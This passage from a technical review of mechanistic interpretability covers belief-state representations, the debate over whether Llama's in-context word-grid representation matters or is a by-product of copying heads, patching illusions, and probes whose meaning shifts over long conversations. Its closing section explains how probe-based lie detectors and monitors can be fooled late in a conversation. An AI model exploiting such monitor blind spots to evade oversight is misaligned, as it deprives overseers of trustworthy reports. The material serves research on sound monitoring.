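The same account doesn't work for RRXOR. An earlier bit gives information about the current hidden state only when the model combines it with other bits, so its individual correction is zero. A small transformer trained on RRXOR still developed attention weights that declined with distance, mainly in its last layer, and the formula doesn't predict this.

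### Which distinctions do small models keep?

In a toy experiment in 2026, a transformer kept representing information after it could no longer affect any future token. The information was about a random "coin" in the data source, which influenced the tokens for a while and then stopped. Removing this information from the model after that point had no effect on its predictions, whereas removing it earlier made them much worse.

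When there was only one coin, models with a narrower residual stream still represented it, perhaps because attention could recover it from the context. When there were several, narrower models lost the oldest ones first. So a model can keep representing a distinction that is no longer useful, and when it stops may depend more on limited space than on usefulness.

Models can also drop distinctions that would be useful. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five independent sources into one stream of tokens, with one token for each of the 432 combinations of outputs. Representing a joint belief about all five sources would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, whereas representing a separate belief about each takes only two dimensions per source, or ten in total.

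The model had a 120-dimensional residual stream, but 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in its activations. The beliefs about the five sources lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Here too, whether the belief state is represented linearly depends on which variables one tests. The probability that the first source is in one state and the second in another is the product of two separate probabilities, so a linear probe can't compute it exactly from the separate beliefs.

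The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. Each replacement hid the outputs of all five sources at once. This made the ideal beliefs about the sources correlated, so five separate beliefs no longer contained all the useful information. The models still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions early in training. When the noise was high, they later expanded into more dimensions and recovered some of the lost information. With 20% random tokens, they stayed close to the separate beliefs.

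This shows that training initially favours a compact representation, even when that representation makes predictions worse. But in all these sources, the next-token probabilities determine the beliefs, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model separates beliefs that give the same next-token probabilities, as individual layers failed to do with RRXOR.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) extends the method to a language model trained on text with a hidden variable that moved among eight states arranged in a ring. A regression on a single layer recovered the beliefs on held-out documents, although they were noisier than an ideal observer's. The R² was only about 0.08 lower for a control model that was trained on the eight states equally often but hadn't learned how one state leads to the next. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the current state, which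 becomes easy after enough text, and only a small part seems to reflect learning how the hidden variable moves.

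## Does the model use the structure found in its activations?

Structure in a model's activations may be a by-product of some other computation. When Llama 3.1 8B reads a long random walk through a grid of words, its activations come to resemble the grid, but the model seems to predict the next word mostly by copying. Removing the grid-like part of the activations still makes the predictions somewhat worse, and researchers disagree about why. A direction that a model uses can change meaning during a conversation.

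### A grid of words

*In-Context Learning of Representations* (*ICLR*; Core Francisco Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 16 unrelated words placed at random on a 4 × 4 grid. (This is not the Park who worked on the causal inner product.) The prompts were sequences such as "apple bird milk sand", in which each word is a neighbour of the one before. They never included the grid itself. The model had to predict any neighbour of the current word.

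For each word, the researchers averaged the residual stream after layer 26 of 32 over the latest 50 tokens. They plotted the 16 averages along their first two principal components, the directions in which the averages vary most. With enough context, the plot looked like the grid. In a later reproduction, the total probability the model gave to valid next words reached about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 tokens.

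The new structure can exist alongside an old one. When the words were days of the week arranged around a ring in a scrambled order, the first two principal components still showed the calendar order, and the next two showed the scrambled ring.

The distances between neighbouring words reached their minimum shortly before accuracy rose quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the reorganisation "allows the model to perform well" on the task. They tested whether the model might simply be copying, but assumed that it could copy perfectly after seeing a word once or twice. With 25 words, a given word has a 1 − (24/25)^50 ≈ 87% chance of appearing in the first 50 tokens, so perfect copying would succeed early. Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then faster, which rules out instant copying but not copying that becomes more reliable with repetition.

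Park and colleagues also ran a small causal test, changing the current word's first two coordinates to those of another word. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. Changing three coordinates raised this to 68%. They describe this as some causal effect, not a full explanation. The activations may also already contain the model's prediction. If so, the change would alter the answer directly rather than a location that later layers look up.

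### Copying is enough

In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi (2026) proposes a simpler account and points out that an induction head can do the task without a map, because any word that followed "apple" earlier is a valid step from "apple". The grid has 24 edges, which the walk can cross in either direction, so a walk of 1,400 tokens makes each of the 48 possible steps about 29 times.

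Arditi tested this by setting the outputs of selected attention heads to zero, including induction heads and the previous-token heads they rely on.

| Heads removed | Probability of valid next words | Grid visible? |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | yes |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | not reported |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 0.40 | yes |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 0.30 | no |

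The third row is the most informative. Removing the induction heads leaves the grid in place, but the model does much worse, so the grid alone isn't enough for good predictions. Removing the previous-token heads can't show whether the grid is necessary, because it damages both the grid and the copying circuit.

### How mixing neighbours produces a grid

Arditi suggests that previous-token heads create the grid by accident. Suppose a smaller grid has "apple" and "bird" in the top row and "milk" and "sand" below them. If the four words have perpendicular vectors of length one, every pair is the same distance apart, √2 ≈ 1.41, so the vectors show no trace of the grid.

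Now add to each vector the average of its two neighbours' vectors:

- apple: (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0)
- bird: (0.5, 1, 0, 0.5)
- milk: (0.5, 0, 1, 0.5)
- sand: (0, 0.5, 0.5, 1)

The difference between "apple" and "bird" is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), which has length 1. The difference between "apple" and "sand" is (1, 0, 0, −1), which still has length 1.41. All four neighbouring pairs are now 1 apart and both diagonal pairs are 1.41 apart, so the four points form a square and lie exactly in a plane. A plot of the first two principal components would show a 2 × 2 grid.

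On a larger grid, mixing preserves differences that change gradually from one side to the other and weakens those that alternate between neighbours. Principal components then show the largest remaining differences. Arditi started with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers, mixed each one with its neighbours once, and got a clear 4 × 4 grid.

In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour of the current one, so a previous-token head mixes one neighbour into each activation. Averaging the activations for many occurrences of "apple" then combines all its neighbours. The complete grid may therefore exist only in the researchers' averages, while each activation contains just the current word and the previous one. Consistent with this, individual activations for "math" after "plane" tended to lie between the averages for the two words.

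The neighbour-mixing account is incomplete because real attention heads transform what they copy and the model has many layers. Neighbour mixing alone also doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only after many tokens, since previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt.

### Removing the grid

Jack Ransome's *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (2026) tried to reconcile the two accounts by removing the grid from the activations. Ransome combined the principal components from ten walks over the same grid into a three-dimensional subspace, then deleted that subspace while the model read new walks.

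| Removed | Probability of valid next words |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.4% |
| A random three-dimensional subspace | 89.7% |
| The grid subspace | 69.5% |
| 32 "copy heads" | 28% |
| The grid subspace and the 32 heads | 20% |

Guessing would give 18.8%. The "copy heads" seem to be Arditi's previous-token heads, since removing them gave similar results. Ransome concludes that the grid is part, but not all, of how these heads help the model.

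The random subspace is a weak control, however. The grid subspace contains some of the largest differences between the 16 words, so deleting it makes the words harder to tell apart, which could disrupt copying even if the model doesn't use the grid. Three random dimensions out of 4,096 contain almost none of those differences. A better control would delete three other dimensions in which the words differ by a similar amount.

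Another of Ransome's results supports neighbour mixing. When the same words were in new places on the grid, the grid appeared in a largely different subspace. This makes sense if a word's position in the plot depends on which neighbours the model has mixed into its representation.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that the model uses copying and a representation of the whole graph at the same time. They alternated walks on a grid and a ring that shared 16 words, and found the two shapes in perpendicular subspaces. In their view, copying local transitions would produce a single blend. But mixing in neighbours from both graphs would strengthen patterns that vary gradually over either one, so it isn't clear that the result rules out neighbour mixing.

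One causal test copied the last token's activation from a walk on one graph into a walk on another. From about layer 26, copying the activation favoured the first graph's steps, even those that never occurred in the second walk. But those steps may have occurred in the first walk, so the copied activation could already have contained a prediction made by induction heads.

Steering the model with the average difference between grid and ring activations achieved 45% of the shift from ring to grid predictions, while a random vector of the same length and a vector computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect. The model can therefore respond to a general signal for which graph it is on. Steering worked less well for steps missing from the prompt, which suggests that copying still matters.

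### Using the grid for another task

A model that can use its map of the grid should be able to answer other questions about the grid. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave models a random walk, followed by pairs of words that illustrated a rule such as "move two steps down" without stating it. The walk never makes such a move in one step, so a model can't get the answer by copying from the walk.

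Four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters reached only about 40% accuracy on the 4 × 4 grid. They did much better when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, with some exceeding 75%, so the rule wasn't the main obstacle. The activations mirrored the grid during the walk, but less closely when the same words appeared in the examples. Lepori and colleagues call such representations largely "inert" because the model doesn't use them for the new task, even though researchers can decode them.

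Solved examples in the prompt can lead a model to use a representation that it otherwise leaves unused. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 solved problems before the question, each with its own random walk and arrangement of words. Accuracy rose in nine models from seven families, but probes could recover the current graph equally well with or without the solved problems.

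Adding solved problems to the prompt moved the graph to a different subspace, so probes trained on prompts with solved problems failed on prompts without them. Erasing the graph's subspace also did more harm, relative to erasing a random one, when the prompt included solved problems. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that the models used the graph more in that case, but still only partially. They note that the models may also have learned shortcuts, such as eliminating unlikely answers.

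### A patch can create its own pathway

Even a successful intervention can be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with a network that has one input x, three hidden units and one output y:

h = x · (1, 0, 1)

y = 0 · h_1 + 2 · h_2 + 1 · h_3

The third unit alone determines the output, which always equals the input. The first unit also copies the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero.

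Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the activation from x = 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The patch adds (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This happens because the patch turns a difference in the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, into activation in the second, which no input ever activates. The result could therefore mislead us into thinking we had found the direction that carries x. Patching along the first or second unit alone leaves the output at 1.

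The patch is also fairly small, with a length of 2.8, compared with 5.7 for the natural difference between the two hidden vectors. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that, in general, a learned patch can activate such a pathway without being larger than the natural difference, so checking its size isn't enough.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the right answer is "Mary". The researchers searched for a direction that encodes which name came first, and patched activations along it between sentences with the names in opposite orders. The table shows how much this reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

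| What they patched | MLP neurons in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that relevant later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction depends mostly on a part that has no effect on the MLP's output, and patching all the neurons doesn't help at all. The residual stream direction passes both checks. The researchers argue that the stream is less prone to this illusion because everything computed earlier at that position passes through it. An MLP can have far more directions that don't affect its output. In this model, 3,072 neurons write to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect.

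This illusion probably doesn't explain the grid results, because principal components follow differences that occur naturally between activations and so leave out directions that never vary. But giving one word another word's coordinates can still produce a combination that never occurs when the model runs normally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. This is harmless if the change has no effect on later layers, but not if it activates hidden pathways.

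### What a sound test needs

A sound test should connect the direction to the components that write and read it. Makelov and colleagues showed that earlier attention heads write to the residual-stream direction they studied, and that this direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one the relevant later heads are most sensitive to. Nobody has traced the grid's coordinates this way.

Controls should remove the same amount of relevant information, not just the same number of dimensions. Erasure may also need repeating, because one pass can leave copies of the information elsewhere. Matsutani and colleagues therefore ran 20 rounds of retraining their probe and erasing again. They acknowledge that their random control doesn't rule out effects from removing other useful information.

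The test should also use a case where the competing accounts predict different answers. For example, the walk could go from "apple" to "bird" many times but never from "bird" to "apple". A model with a map of an undirected grid should still predict "apple" as a possible next word after "bird", while an induction head would have no earlier example of that step to copy.

### Directions that change meaning during a conversation

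The results of a causal test on short prompts may not hold for long ones. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two wrong answers. On new questions, the probes scored the false answers as more factual than the true ones.

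The probe might have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore trained new probes on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so the direction had to identify true answers in both. They tested these probes on a conversation about the model's consciousness and another in which the model makes spiritual claims about chakras.

Scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but scores for questions related to each conversation reversed. The model's own accuracy fell from 78% to zero on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

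Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations follow the role it is playing. When the model argued both sides of whether it was conscious, the scores switched back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories changed the scores much less. If so, the direction may always have represented "true according to the current speaker", and researchers couldn't distinguish this from "true" using short prompts.

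The effect of steering can also reverse depending on the context. The researchers found a direction that made the model answer "yes" more often to questions about chakras when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, the same intervention made it answer "no" more often. The effect on questions about consciousness was more consistent.

The study covers only a few conversations and doesn't identify the mechanism. The factuality probes read activations after the answer had been given, so they don't show what caused the answer. The reversal was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and largely absent in a 4-billion-parameter one.

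Still, the results are a problem for lie detectors and other monitors that rely on probes trained on short prompts. A probe could give a false statement a high factuality score late in a conversation. Testing it on general questions at that point wouldn't reveal the problem, because the scores for those questions barely change. Developers would need to test it on questions about the conversation's subject, in conversations as long as the ones they plan to monitor. The same applies to sparse autoencoders, whose users normally assume that a feature means the same thing throughout a text.
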